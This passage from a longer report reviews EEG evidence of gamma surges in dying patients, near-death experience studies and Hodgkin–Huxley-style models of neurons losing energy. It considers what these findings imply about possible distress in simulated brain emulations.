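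*Enhanced Interplay of Neuronal Coherence and Coupling in the Dying Human Brain* (Vicente, Rizzuto et al., 2022) used a full scalp EEG, but from only one patient, an 87-year-old man who had fallen and bled on both sides of the brain. He had at least 12 seizures after surgery, so doctors were recording his EEG when his heart failed. In the 15 minutes of the recording that the team analysed, activity was suppressed in the left hemisphere from 470 seconds and in both hemispheres from 694 seconds. The team put the cardiac arrest at 720 seconds.

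In the 30 seconds before the arrest, power at 80 to 150 cycles a second was 0.20 square microvolts, about five times its level after the last seizure. After the arrest it dropped to 0.02, lower than at any earlier point. News reports of a surge after death relied instead on relative power, the share of total power that falls in one band. This fast band's share was 0.9% after the seizures, 8.4% just before the arrest and 2.3% after it. The share was higher after the arrest than after the seizures only because the slow waves had weakened even more than the fast ones.

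Vicente and colleagues also looked for phase-amplitude coupling, in which fast waves grow and shrink in step with the cycle of a slower wave. If A(t) is the strength of the fast wave at moment t, φ(t) is the position of the slow wave in its cycle, and N is the number of moments, then

M = |(1/N) × Σ A(t)e^(iφ(t))|

M is large if the fast wave is consistently stronger at one part of the slow cycle. To check whether a value could be due to chance, the team shuffled the data many times and counted how many standard deviations the real M lay above the shuffled ones. Over the left side of the head, M for alpha and the fastest gamma waves was 6.9 standard deviations above the shuffled values while only the left hemisphere was suppressed, and 2.0 above them after the arrest. The strongest coupling came minutes before the heart failed. Such coupling accompanies memory and perception in healthy people,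 and the team speculated that it might support a last "recall of life".

### The Michigan patients

*Surge of neurophysiological coupling and connectivity of gamma oscillations* (Xu, Mihaylova and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed human evidence. Borjigin's laboratory, which had reported the surge in rats ten years earlier, reviewed the recordings of four patients who had died in intensive care at the University of Michigan while on a scalp EEG. Three had brain damage from an earlier cardiac arrest, and one had a large bleed. All were in a coma and had shown no sign of awareness for at least 24 hours. Three had the lowest possible score on the standard coma scale, and the fourth scored one point higher.

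In two of the four patients, a surge began within seconds of the removal of the ventilator, while their hearts were still beating. In one woman it came and went through many stages of dying. In the period before the EEG was suppressed, gamma power at four sites, two over the front of the brain and two over the areas that handle touch and body sensation, was between 2 and 391 times its earlier level. Some of these areas had been nearly silent beforehand, so even modest activity would produce a large ratio.

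Gamma waves also became more coherent within the region at the back of the brain where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, first and most strongly on the left. As the heart slowed, this region became linked to the prefrontal cortex, mostly on the opposite side of the head. The other two patients had no rise in gamma power or coherence. Heart rate rose when the ventilator came off only in the two patients who had a surge. Xu and colleagues suspect that the surge depends on a working autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart and other organs.

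### Patients without a surge

In *EEG of the Dying Brain*, Praditukrit, Singh and Fotedar looked for the same effect in seven terminally ill patients in Cleveland, but fast activity did not increase at any stage. They read the recordings without knowing when the ventilator had been withdrawn. In four patients, continuous slow waves gave way to short bursts separated by silence. The other three already showed this burst pattern at the start. The silent gaps lengthened from a second or two to as much as 30 seconds. Background activity then stayed suppressed for a median of 31 minutes, until doctors declared death or the heart signal disappeared.

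Matory, Alkhachroum and colleagues (2021), in *Electrocerebral Signature of Cardiac Death*, studied 19 patients and used their blood pressure and heart rate to estimate when blood stopped reaching the brain. After that point, the total power of the EEG and its coherence fell. Slow waves usually make up most of the total power, so a small rise in gamma could have gone unnoticed. But the fall in coherence is the opposite of what Borjigin's group found in rats. In two patients, some brain activity continued after the final heartbeat.

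| Study | Patients | Recording | Fast activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chawla and colleagues, 2009 | 7 | Forehead monitor | Spike in all 7 readings; gamma confirmed in 1 |
| Chawla and colleagues, later series | 28, plus 7 already brain-dead | Forehead monitor | Spike in 13 of the 28 |
| Vicente and colleagues | 1 | Full scalp EEG | Rose before the cardiac arrest and fell after it |
| Xu and colleagues | 4 | Full scalp EEG | Surge in 2, within seconds of losing the ventilator |
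| Matory and colleagues | 19 | Intensive-care EEG | Not reported separately; total power and coherence fell |
| Praditukrit and colleagues | 7 | Scalp EEG with video | No increase |

Evidently, not all dying people have a surge. The table can't show how common surges are, because the studies used different equipment, measured time from different events and chose their patients in different ways. Striking single cases are also more likely to be published than dull ones.

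### Whether gamma activity is a sign of consciousness

Xu and colleagues' argument depends largely on where the activity occurred. The region that became more connected in their two patients is part of a "hot zone" at the back of the cortex, on which, according to a leading theory, the contents of consciousness depend. When healthy people dream, fast activity in this zone predicts what they will report on waking. Stimulating part of it on the right side has made people with epilepsy feel that they had left their bodies. If the same region becomes active and well connected in a dying brain, the patient might be having an experience that nobody at the bedside can see. The team calls this possibility covert consciousness and accepts that the recordings suggest it but don't demonstrate it. Neither patient survived to say whether she had experienced anything, and the surge may be a by-product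 of the damage.

Seizures might instead explain the surges. Both of Xu's patients with a surge had a history of seizures, one only during pregnancies and the other in the days before her death. Vicente's patient had also had seizures shortly before he died. Xu's other two patients had no surge and no history of seizures. A specialist found no seizures in the final hours of Xu's recordings, but a scalp EEG can miss a seizure in a small or deep part of the brain.

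Muscles also produce fast electrical signals, and those of the forehead, jaw and neck lie close to scalp electrodes. When researchers temporarily paralysed two volunteers, the gamma power recorded from their scalps fell by a factor of 10 to 200, so most of what had looked like fast brain activity came from muscle. Greyson, van Lommel and Fenwick suspect that muscle also produced the gamma activity in Vicente's patient (*Enhanced Interplay of Neuronal Coherence and Coupling*, 2022). That activity was mainly in the upper range typical of muscle, and was strongest at the front and sides of the head, where muscle interferes most. They also dispute the time of his cardiac arrest, because the heart trace continued past the moment Vicente's team had marked.

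Xu and colleagues checked for muscle signals by separating each recording into its likely sources. They found none in one patient's early surge, although movement during the removal of her breathing tube had probably exaggerated it. In the other patient, muscle signals had contaminated two electrodes at the front. Removing the muscle signals made the surge smaller but did not eliminate it, and the increased coherence at the back of the brain was unaffected. Carton-Leclercq and colleagues' rats still had a burst of fast activity while paralysed, which also counts against a purely muscular explanation.

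Nigel Shaw proposes a third source in *The gamma-band activity model of the near-death experience*. Shaw thinks the surge begins in the amygdala, deep in the temporal lobe, and reaches the electrodes passively through the intervening tissue. If so, the cortex might be doing very little. This doesn't fit the rat data well, because Schramm and colleagues recorded cortical neurons firing rhythmically during the fast phase, but nobody has made comparable recordings from inside neurons in dying people.

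Even if the activity is cortical, it may not mean that the patient is conscious. *What happens in the brain when we die*, a review that Vicente co-wrote, describes an experiment in which gamma waves synchronised across the brain when people recognised a face. But it also covers studies that found gamma activity in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, and others in which people's experience changed while their gamma activity did not. Gamma activity may result from conscious processing without being what makes that processing conscious. In Borjigin's own rats, the absolute power of gamma waves was about the same when they were awake as when they were anaesthetised.

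Borjigin has answered that total power is the wrong measure, and that the synchrony and coupling of gamma waves matter more. However, these measures disagreed in the Michigan patients. The frontal areas where power rose most had few gamma connections to other areas. In one patient, strong coupling continued at a late stage with no increase in power or connectivity. Anyone using gamma activity as a test for consciousness would have to decide in advance which of these results counted.

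The neuroscientist Christof Koch pointed out that if gamma waves underlie near-death experiences, they should also appear when people take a psychedelic that produces something similar. Early recordings of people given DMT, a powerful hallucinogen, mainly showed slow waves and a loss of faster ones. More detailed analyses have since found increased gamma power with both DMT and ketamine, which gives the gamma theory some support. But these recordings come from healthy people with a normal blood supply, whereas all the dying patients had badly injured brains, and Vicente's patient had also received several drugs that alter the EEG.

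The case for consciousness in dying brains is weak at present. Some dying brains probably produce a burst of organised fast activity, since it appears in animals under better-controlled conditions. But the detailed human evidence comes from only three patients, and none of them showed any sign of awareness during the burst.

### What the recordings imply about distress

None of these studies measured distress, but they can narrow down when it might occur. As with the rats, the period before the EEG goes flat matters most, and its length depends on how the blood supply fails. Greyson and colleagues report that when the heart stops suddenly, brain activity begins to decline after about 8 seconds and the EEG is flat within 10 to 20 seconds. When doctors withdraw life support, the brain may receive some blood for many minutes. A modeller who gradually cut off an emulation's simulated energy might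 likewise prolong the period in which it could suffer.

A surge within that period could accompany almost any feeling, or none. It has led some people to hope that the dying have a last vivid and peaceful experience, and *The dying-moment dream hypothesis* extends the idea to a final dream of heaven or hell. But gamma activity also increases during lasting pain. In Xu's patients, the earliest changes came with a faster heartbeat and were in areas that process bodily sensation and receive signals from the brainstem's breathing centre. That pattern fits an alarm reaction to suffocation at least as well as it fits bliss. It could equally be a reflex that the patients didn't feel. Both were in deep comas, so the surge could have distressed them only if it restored the consciousness they seemed to have lost.

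Some of these difficulties would disappear with an emulation. Its operators could read the activity of every simulated neuron directly, without interference from scalp muscles, and compare it with the same brain's activity when awake and well. They would still need to know which patterns go with suffering, and the patients in these studies all died without being able to say what, if anything, they had felt.

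## What people report after the brain has briefly failed

The only direct evidence of how a failing brain feels comes from people who have experienced it and can describe it. Some were revived after their hearts stopped. Others are healthy people who fainted, losing some of the brain's blood supply for a few seconds, or people who had a migraine aura, during which a person who is wide awake can notice a depolarization crossing the cortex. About half of cardiac arrest survivors, or slightly more, remember nothing. The rest describe both calm and fear.

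### Survivors of cardiac arrest

Near-death experiences are vivid episodes that people report after coming close to death. They may include a bright light, a sense of peace, or a feeling of leaving the body. Researchers often identify them with the Greyson scale, which has 16 questions worth up to two points each. A score of seven or more counts as a near-death experience.

Parnia, Spearpoint and colleagues (2014), in *AWARE-AWAreness during REsuscitation*, studied 2,060 cardiac arrests over four years. They interviewed 140 survivors, and 101 of them completed a second interview. Nine per cent had near-death experiences, and another 46% had memories with themes such as fear, violence or persecution, family, bright light, and animals or plants. Two per cent recalled seeing or hearing real events from their own resuscitation.

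In the follow-up, AWARE-II, staff at 25 sites in the United States and Britain showed images on a computer and played sounds through headphones while they tried to restart patients' hearts (Parnia, Keshavarz Shirazi and colleagues, 2023, *AWAreness during REsuscitation*). None of the 28 survivors interviewed could identify the image, and one identified the sounds.

| | AWARE | AWARE-II |
|---|---|---|
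| Cardiac arrests | 2,060 | 567 |
| Survivors interviewed | 140 (101 completed a second interview) | 28, out of 53 survivors |
| No memories | About 45% | 61% |
| Near-death experience | 9% | 21% (6 people) |
| Other memories | 46% | Dream-like (3 people), waking during chest compressions (2), waking afterwards (2) |

The AWARE-II categories add up to 13 people, but only 11 had memories, so some people must be in more than one category. The AWARE figures also depend on how people are counted. *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* (Ross, Jan and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of AWARE survivors who felt they had been aware, without recalling specific events, at 39% instead of 46%.

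Some of these memories come from a brain that was partly working again. According to *Analgesic Use in Patients during Cardio-Pulmonary Resuscitation*, chest compressions sometimes push enough blood to the brain to wake the patient, who may groan, open their eyes or fight the rescuers. AWARE-II also drew on 126 survivors from outside the hospital study, some of whom had misunderstood their medical treatment. *The dying-moment dream hypothesis* gives the example of people who took the pain of resuscitation for torture or a scene from hell. An emulation whose simulated energy failed would not receive chest compressions, so it would not experience this source of terror unless its builders had also simulated a rescue.

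### How common frightening experiences are

Martial, Fritz and colleagues (2025), in *A neuroscientific model of near-death experiences*, sort distressing near-death experiences into three kinds. In "inverse" experiences, the most common kind, people encounter the usual light, tunnel or figures but find them terrifying. "Hellish" experiences involve threatening beings, torment or judgment. The rarest are "void" experiences, in which people feel that they don't exist or are alone in an endless emptiness. Distressing experiences are unusually common among people who were depressed and had attempted suicide.

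Estimates of how often near-death experiences are distressing vary widely. Helena Cassol and colleagues (2019) studied accounts that 123 people had volunteered and classed about 14% as distressing. For *Migraine aura, a predictor of near-death experiences in a crowdsourced study*, Daniel Kondziella and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,037 people from 35 countries through a website that pays people to take part in research. Of the 286 who reported a near-death experience, 81 scored seven or more on the Greyson scale. Leaving out neutral experiences, 49% of these 81 people's experiences were pleasant and the rest were unpleasant.

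How researchers recruit participants probably explains part of this difference. People with a beautiful story may be keener to contact a researcher than people who would rather forget what happened. The online participants received the same payment whatever they answered, so they had less reason to come forward with a good story. But Kondziella's team did not ask what had caused each experience, and 42% of those who claimed one said their lives had not truly been in danger. The survey therefore can't show how often a cardiac arrest is frightening.

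The Greyson scale also favours pleasant experiences. It awards points for peace, joy and a sense of harmony with the universe, but none for fear. A person who felt terror and a slowing of time, but nothing else, would score one or two points and would not count as having had a near-death experience. In the online survey, only 13% of the experiences below the cut-off were pleasant, again leaving out neutral ones. Studies that report only confirmed near-death experiences can therefore make close calls with death seem calmer than they are.

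A few of the written accounts suggest that fear and calm can follow each other. One man's throat closed until he began to black out. He was afraid at first, then felt great peace and accepted that he would die. A woman in severe allergic shock saw a peaceful figure made of light, then felt horrible pain, briefly floated above her body, and woke up. The man's fear came while his brain was still working fairly well. If that order is typical, later calm would not make up for a slow and frightening start, but a few anecdotes can't establish how typical it is.

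### Sudden loss of blood flow in healthy people

Cardiac arrest survivors are usually ill, drugged and injured. To find out what a loss of blood flow does by itself, Rossen, Kabat and Anderson (1943) cut off the blood to the brains of healthy young men with a neck cuff that inflated in a fraction of a second. The men's eyes stopped moving, their vision narrowed, and many felt tingling. They lost consciousness after about 5 to 11 seconds, usually around 7. Some had a brief convulsion as the blood returned.

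That interval is too short for much carbon dioxide to build up, so these men had little time to feel suffocated. It also fits the animal recordings, in which the EEG stays roughly normal for about 10 seconds after the oxygen supply fails. If an emulation's simulated blood supply stopped everywhere at once, and it responded as these men did, it might have about seven seconds of simulated time to notice anything.

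In 1994 Thomas Lempert and colleagues filmed 56 fainting episodes in healthy volunteers, who made themselves faint by breathing fast, standing up and straining. Those who passed out completely were unconscious for about 12 seconds on average. Most of them jerked, often with their eyes open, which could look like distress. Yet when the volunteers woke, about 60% described seeing or hearing things, and some of their accounts resembled pleasant near-death experiences.

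Pilots can also lose consciousness in a centrifuge, a machine that spins them until blood drains from their heads. James and Angela Whinnery reviewed 500 of these blackouts in 1990. Some pilots had short dreams, often as they came round. Others did not realise they had been unconscious, so a person can lose consciousness completely and not remember it seconds later.

In a 2024 experiment by Martial and colleagues, healthy volunteers fainted while researchers recorded their EEG. Those who reported something like a near-death experience had more slow activity, in the delta and theta bands. Richer experiences went with stronger slow waves in certain regions, including the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes. This suggests that such an experience does not require a gamma surge like those seen in some dying patients.

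These volunteers knew they were safe, and their blood flow came back within seconds, long before their neurons could lose their charge. Their reports therefore apply only to the first part of an energy failure. The reports suggest that a sudden loss of blood flow can be painless, but they can't show how it feels to someone who is afraid of dying, or whether people feel anything later in the failure.

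### Migraine aura

In the 1940s the Brazilian physiologist Aristides Leão proposed that migraine aura and a failure of the brain's circulation involve the same kind of change in neurons. *Migraine Aura, Transient Ischemic Attacks, Stroke, and Dying of the Brain* (Lemale, Lückl and colleagues, 2022) reviews the evidence that he was right. The main difference is that in an aura the tissue has enough energy to recharge, and the symptoms usually disappear without lasting harm.

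Of the 254 people in Kondziella's survey who had experienced an aura, 91% reported visual disturbances, such as flashing lights, spots or zigzag lines. Some had numbness or tingling (24%), weakness (19%) or trouble speaking (8%). A first aura may be alarming because it can resemble a stroke, but most of these symptoms don't hurt.

This is reassuring about the wave itself, and it also gives some idea of what a partial failure of an emulation might feel like. During an aura, one region goes wrong while most of the brain keeps working, so the person can notice the fault and worry about it. What they experience depends on where the fault is. A wave crossing the visual cortex produces zigzags, but a fault in an emulation's regions involved in pain or fear might be much worse, and the people in this survey can't tell us how that would feel.

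Kondziella and colleagues also found that near-death experiences were more common among people with a history of aura (13.0%) than among people without (6.1%). The odds were 2.29 times as high, and adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that a brain prone to auras might depolarize earlier as it dies, while the rest of the cortex is still active enough for the person to perceive the wave.

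The link only weakly supports that idea. The researchers advertised the study as a "Survey on NDE and headache", which may have attracted people with both. About 24% of participants met the criteria for aura, while studies of the general population find about 4%. The near-death experiences may not have happened during an aura, so the survey does not show that a depolarization feels like a near-death experience. Most people with auras had never had one. *The Neurology of Death and the Dying Brain* concludes that migraine aura is neither necessary nor sufficient to explain these experiences.

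### The NEPTUNE model and its critics

Martial and colleagues propose an explanation of near-death experiences called NEPTUNE, the Neurophysiological Evolutionary Psychological Theory Understanding Near-death Experience. It focuses on cardiac arrest, when blood flow fails, the brain runs short of oxygen and ATP, and carbon dioxide makes it more acidic. The acidity opens channels that let sodium into neurons, which makes them more likely to fire. The neurons then release large amounts of neurotransmitters, as in the animal experiments. Many of these linger because the brain needs energy to clear them. In asphyxiated rats, serotonin rose to as much as 100 to 200 times its normal level, and dopamine rose more than sevenfold within a minute.

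The model links these chemicals to different parts of the experience. Serotonin has a calming effect when it acts on 5-HT1A receptors. Endorphins, the body's own opioids, and GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, may add to the calm. Serotonin may also cause visions by acting on 5-HT2A receptors, as psychedelic drugs do. Dopamine might make the experience seem more real than ordinary life. Noradrenaline, acetylcholine and glutamate would help store it in memory.

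Some people may be more susceptible to near-death experiences than others. Many who report them are also prone to dissociation, a feeling of being detached from oneself or one's surroundings. Others have REM intrusions, in which features of dreaming sleep, such as hallucinations or paralysis, occur while they are awake. In an earlier online survey by Kondziella's team, 47% of people with near-death experiences had also had REM intrusions, compared with 17% of other respondents. Martial and colleagues think the calm and detachment may have evolved from the way some animals play dead when they can't fight or flee.

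The model's account of fear is more tentative. The 5-HT1A receptor may affect whether an experience is pleasant or frightening, while the 5-HT2A receptor may shape what the person sees. The model does not explain void experiences well. The same chemistry could also cause alarm, since noradrenaline is part of the body's fight-or-flight response.

If NEPTUNE is right, the calm depends on chemicals that many brain models leave out. An emulation with ion channels and pumps but no serotonin or endorphins might reproduce the terminal depolarization without the calm before it. Anaesthesia also complicates matters, because in one experiment, dogs that died suddenly had raised endorphin levels only if they had not been anaesthetised beforehand. But a properly anaesthetised animal has less need of endorphins, because it should feel nothing.

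Bruce Greyson, who devised the Greyson scale, and Marieta Pehlivanova argue that NEPTUNE leaves out contrary evidence, according to UVA School of Medicine's *New Model Fails to Explain Near-Death Experiences, Scientists Say* (2026). Both work in a University of Virginia division that studies phenomena outside conventional accounts of consciousness. They say that neurological hallucinations typically involve a single sense and soon fade from memory, whereas people often remember the sights, sounds and smells of a near-death experience for decades. They add that electrical stimulation of the junction between the temporal and parietal lobes does not reproduce the full experience of leaving one's body.

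Martial and colleagues concede the last point in their review, and suggest that stimulating one small area leaves out the flood of transmitters and the activity of other regions. In *Reply to ‘Limitations of neurocentric models for near-death experiences’* (2025), a response to two other critics, they argue that near-death experiences fit the standard psychiatric definition of a hallucination. They also say no study has given robust evidence of anyone perceiving real events in a way neuroscience can't explain.

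Another critic, Birk Engmann, doubts that the model is new and questions its evolutionary explanation, because similar experiences also occur when nobody's life is in danger. Martial and colleagues answer in *Reply to ‘Perils and pitfalls of near-death experience research’* (2025) that their model is the first to combine several levels of explanation. They add that some features, such as going limp, might have helped animals only in particular encounters with predators.

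Engmann's second objection matters a great deal for emulations. Kondziella and Martial (2022) acknowledge in *Response to*, a reply to an earlier critic, that no data show a difference between near-death experiences during a cardiac arrest and those during a near miss in traffic, when the brain has plenty of oxygen. A lack of energy therefore can't be necessary for such an experience, and feeling in danger may be enough to trigger it. If so, an emulation that didn't know it was failing might feel neither the fear nor the calm that people report, and one that had been warned might feel both before anything went wrong.

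NEPTUNE has not been tested as a whole. It is still unclear which parts of the cascade are necessary, and nobody has measured these transmitters in a person who then described a near-death experience.

*The dying-moment dream hypothesis* (Recai Kayış, 2026) is more speculative. Kayış proposes that a dying brain, cut off from its senses, builds a last dream from the person's most emotional memories. Guilt or trauma would make the dream frightening, and secure relationships would make it comforting. Accounts differ between cultures, which fits the idea that memory supplies the imagery. Western accounts often include a tunnel, while Japanese ones may include a river and Thai ones messengers of the god of death.

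Kayış also suggests that a few seconds of crowded brain activity might feel endless. Most people in Kondziella's survey who claimed a near-death experience said that time had sped up or slowed down, but that falls far short of feeling endless. Researchers could test the prediction that people with severe trauma or anxiety will have more hellish experiences, and finding no such link would count strongly against the hypothesis. They could never check the claim that the dream is a person's last experience, because anyone who describes it has survived.

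### Whether the reports can be trusted

A memory of a cardiac arrest may not come from the arrest. The person could have had the experience in the seconds before fainting, while chest compressions were supplying some blood, or as the brain recovered. Martial and colleagues think the experience may be more likely to happen during the slow recovery after resuscitation than during the brief burst of fast activity. People's own sense of when it happened doesn't settle the question, because a dream can seem on waking to have lasted all night.

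Matching memories to brain recordings might have answered the question, but AWARE-II had almost no data for doing so. An online summary of *AWAreness during REsuscitation* states that only two of the 28 people interviewed had EEG data, and neither had a near-death experience. Parnia and colleagues did find EEG activity of a kind seen in conscious people as late as 35 to 60 minutes into resuscitation, despite very low oxygen levels in the brain. This shows that some patients' brains were active during resuscitation, but not what those patients were experiencing.

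People may also alter a memory as they try to make sense of it. Martial and colleagues cite an experiment in which coma survivors with near-death experiences were more likely than other coma survivors to "remember" things that had not happened. The details of their near-death experiences, and perhaps the emotional tone, could therefore have changed by the time anyone asked, though this doesn't mean that they invented the experiences.

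The opposite error, assuming that people who remember nothing felt nothing, is at least as important here. They may have felt something and failed to store it. Noradrenaline strengthens memory, so a stressful moment might be easier to recall than a dull one, but a brain without enough energy may be unable to form any lasting memory. The pilots who did not know they had blacked out show that a person can lose all memory of an episode. Ross and colleagues suggest that awareness during an arrest might contribute to the anxiety and post-traumatic stress that many survivors develop, even in those who don't recall it. The illness, the intensive care and the shock of having nearly died could also explain those symptoms.

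Survivors are also an unusual group. Only 53 of the 567 patients in AWARE-II lived, and the researchers interviewed just over half of them. People who survive in good enough health to answer questions probably had shorter arrests or better blood flow during resuscitation than those who died, and people whose brains failed completely can't be interviewed at all. The 126 additional survivors were even less representative because, according to *New evidence indicates patients recall death experiences*, they already reported having memories.

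### The balance of calm, fear and nothing

The best guess is that people whose brains fail suddenly have a few seconds of strange sensations, followed by nothing or by a dream that may well be pleasant. The cuff, fainting and centrifuge reports all support this, and researchers knew exactly when the blood flow fell in those cases. People who report nothing may have forgotten an experience, but it would have been short, because the cortex usually falls silent within about 20 seconds in a sudden arrest.

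The outlook is worse for a slow or interrupted failure. The person has time to understand what is happening, and a rescue may bring them back to consciousness in pain or confusion. AWARE survivors reported fear and persecution often enough that we shouldn't assume the experience of a failing brain will be comforting. But much of this fear seems to come from suffocation, injury, medical treatment or knowing they were in danger, and an emulation's builders could leave most of those out.

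Researchers could in principle date an emulation's memories much more precisely than a patient's. They could save its state at many points during a simulated energy failure, restore the energy in each copy, and ask each one what it remembered. Comparing the answers would show when memories formed and stopped forming. However, the experiment would put an emulation through states that might be distressing, and each revived copy would also have to recover.

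## Computer models of neurons that run out of energy

Researchers have simulated part of the dying process in single neurons and small networks. They switch off a model's ion pumps or cut their energy supply, then keep the program running while the simulated cells lose their charge. These models show what an emulation would have to include to die as living tissue does. None of them copies a particular brain, and few people would expect one simulated neuron to feel anything.

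Zandt, ten Haken and colleagues (2011) built one of the simplest of these models in *Neural Dynamics during Anoxia and the “Wave of Death”*. They wanted to explain a slow wave that another team had recorded in rats after decapitation, when the EEG had gone flat. That team thought the wave might come from neurons dying together.

### The equations

Most detailed neuron models descend from equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. Zandt's version has two compartments, the inside of the cell and the fluid around it, with a membrane between them. Sodium and potassium cross the membrane through permanent leaks and through channels that open and close with the voltage. Chloride only leaks. The membrane voltage V changes according to

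C dV/dt = −(I_Na + I_K + I_Cl)

where C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and the three currents are

I_Na = (g_Na m³h + g_NaL)(V − E_Na)
I_K = (g_K n⁴ + g_KL)(V − E_K)
I_Cl = g_ClL(V − E_Cl)

Each g measures how easily an ion can pass, and L marks the leaks. The numbers m and n run from 0 to 1 and describe how far the sodium and potassium channels have opened. The number h is the fraction of sodium channels still available. It falls towards 0 when the voltage stays high, because the channels then inactivate and can't open again until the voltage drops.

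Each E is the voltage at which an ion would flow in and out at equal rates. For potassium,

E_K = (kT/e) ln([K]out / [K]in)

where the brackets stand for concentrations and kT/e is about 26.7 millivolts at body temperature.

Hodgkin and Huxley treated these E values as constants, since a single spike moves too few ions to change the concentrations noticeably. Hübel and Dahlem (2014), in *Dynamics from Seconds to Hours in Hodgkin-Huxley Model with Time-Dependent Ion Concentrations*, point out that this restricts the equations to events lasting milliseconds. A dying neuron changes over minutes, so Zandt and colleagues also had to track the ions. If P is the rate of the sodium–potassium pump, expressed as a change in concentration, their equations are essentially

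d[K]out/dt = γβI_K − 2βP − G − D
d[Na]in/dt = −γI_Na − 3P

Potassium builds up outside the cell as it flows out. The pump carries some back in, glia (supporting cells) absorb some (G), and some diffuses into the blood (D). Sodium builds up inside the cell as it flows in, and the pump expels it. The inward flow of sodium counts as a negative current. The constant γ converts current into concentration, and β is the ratio of the volume inside the cell to the volume outside, which the team set at 2.

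At rest these flows balance, and the voltage stays at −68 millivolts. Potassium is at 139 millimoles per litre inside the cell and 3.8 outside, while sodium is at 20 inside and 144 outside. The model neuron also responds normally, firing one spike after a short pulse of current and repeatedly if the current continues.

### What happens when the pumps stop

To simulate a loss of oxygen and glucose, the team set P, G and D to zero and allowed the chloride concentrations to change. The channels and leaks kept working, so potassium leaked out of the cell and accumulated, which raised E_K. There is so little potassium outside a resting neuron that even a small increase raises E_K considerably. Going from 3.8 to 7.6 millimoles per litre would raise it by more than 18 millivolts. Sodium entering the cell lowered E_Na and partly offset this effect, but the membrane voltage still rose by about 0.7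 millivolts a second.

At 28.7 seconds the voltage reached the firing threshold, and the neuron began to fire although nothing had stimulated it. Over the next 7 seconds its firing rate rose from 10 to 500 spikes a second. Each spike let out more potassium, which raised the average voltage and brought on the next spike sooner. In the last two of those seconds the average voltage rose sharply from −50 to −20 millivolts, while the spikes shrank to nothing. The neuron then stopped firing because its sodium channels stayed inactivated, which is called depolarization block. The remaining differences in ion concentration across the membrane faded over about a minute, and after about ten minutes the cell had settled at −20 millivolts.

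The sudden depolarization doesn't need a sudden cause. Siemkowicz and Hansen, who had measured ions in rats' brains, suggested that it begins when the last of the glucose runs out and the pumps stop. In Zandt's run the pumps stop completely at the start, but the depolarization still comes half a minute later, because of the feedback between spikes and potassium. It follows from the rules that also produce ordinary spikes, without anyone having programmed it into the model, so the builders of an emulation could include one without intending to.

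A more detailed model behaves similarly. Sætra, Einevoll and Halnes (2020), in *An electrodiffusive, ion conserving Pinsky-Rinzel model with homeostatic mechanisms*, simulated a neuron from the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. The model has separate compartments for the cell body and the dendrite, the branch that receives signals. When they turned off the neuron's pumps, its voltage rose for about 48 seconds, and the cell fired a burst and went into depolarization block. The cell kept a small negative voltage because large, negatively charged molecules can't leave it. Charpier reports that a calculation based on these trapped molecules predicts about −20 millivolts, close to what electrodes measure in rats.

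### From a single cell to a wave in the EEG

An EEG usually depends on how neurons influence each other, so a model of one neuron can't reproduce it. Zandt and colleagues argue that it can when neurons run out of energy, because the synapses have already stopped working and each neuron fails alone. They added up the voltages of many copies of the model neuron, with their timing spread over 300 milliseconds. The total climbed slowly, jumped, and then stayed high.

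The model's output is a step, whereas the rats' EEG showed a wave that rose and fell. The difference comes from the recording equipment, which had a high-pass filter that removed changes slower than about one cycle in ten seconds. When the team applied a similar filter to the model's output, the slow climb largely vanished and the jump became a large swing. The plateau also vanished, because it was hardly changing, and the trace returned to zero, much like the rats' wave. But the model's neurons had not recovered when the wave ended. They were still stuck near −20 millivolts.

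The timing fits less well, because the model's voltage jumps about 35 seconds after the pumps stop, while the wave in awake rats came at about 50 seconds. Zandt and colleagues attribute the delay to ATP left in the tissue, which would keep real pumps going for a while. They also had to assume that the neurons fail almost together, because a single depolarization spreads far too slowly to cross a rat's brain during the wave. They suggest that depolarization starts in many places at once when the blood supply stops everywhere.

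### Why the wave does not mark death

The researchers who recorded the wave had proposed using it to determine brain death. Zandt and colleagues reject this, because in principle a fresh supply of ATP would let the pumps recharge a neuron in depolarization block. They cite rats whose EEG activity returned 15 minutes after a period of silence caused by a complete loss of blood flow, and slices of human cortex that survived for weeks in a dish after being taken from donors who had been dead for several hours. They would rather call the event "cerebral anoxic depolarization".

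Their simulation did not include a recovery, and later models suggest that restarting the pumps may not be enough. *Bistable Dynamics Underlying Excitability of Ion Homeostasis in Neuron Models* describes how a neuron with changing ion concentrations can have two stable states, one charged and one almost fully discharged. According to *Anions Govern Cell Volume*, a model neuron that relies only on its pumps can remain discharged even when the pumps work normally. If the model also includes glia, the neuron recovers after about 80 seconds. *Ion dynamics at the energy-deprived tripartite synapse* models a synapse with a neighbouring glial cell, and finds that blocking the neuron's sodium channels could also make the system recover.

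An emulation might therefore stay discharged after its operators had restored its simulated energy, particularly if its builders had left out the glia.

### What the single-neuron model leaves out

Experiments support the core of Zandt's explanation. The 2014 review *How does Spreading Depression Spread?* reports that the two voltage-controlled channels in the original Hodgkin–Huxley model can account for the voltage patterns of rat neurons as they depolarize in a dish. Sodium channel blockers such as lidocaine can prevent or delay the depolarization in tissue. Lemale and colleagues describe a similar course in living brains, where neurons lose about 90% of their charge within a few seconds, the loss seems to pause, and then they lose the rest.

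Zandt's model also omits glutamate receptors and the potassium channels that open when ATP runs low. In slices of hippocampus, researchers completely blocked the depolarization by combining drugs against glutamate receptors with drugs against several kinds of channel. In rats, the potassium channels help to make neurons more negative before the final depolarization, whereas the model's voltage rises from the start. The model is therefore a good guide to the end of the dying process but a poor one to the first minute, when an animal is most likely to feel something.

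### Switching off the pump or stopping the program

Suppose an operator wants to end a run while Zandt's neuron is at rest. The operator could set the pump to zero, as the team did. The published code for Hübel and Dahlem's model has a pump coefficient, z, that can change during a run for this purpose. The solver, the part of the program that calculates each state from the one before, would keep working out how many ions leak and which channels open, and the neuron would go through the climb, the discharge and the block.

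The operator could instead stop the solver. The last state would remain unchanged, at −68 millivolts with 3.8 millimoles of potassium outside the cell. No ions would leak, because the solver calculates the leakage. If the solver started again with the pumps on, the neuron would continue from rest, however long the pause had lasted.

A living neuron can't stop all at once. Its pumps need energy but its leaks don't, so when it loses energy, the pumps stop, the leaks continue and the neuron discharges. A computer needs electricity to calculate both the leaks and the pumps, so a power cut that stopped every part of it at once would leave the two in balance. A hardware fault that stopped only some of the calculations could upset that balance.

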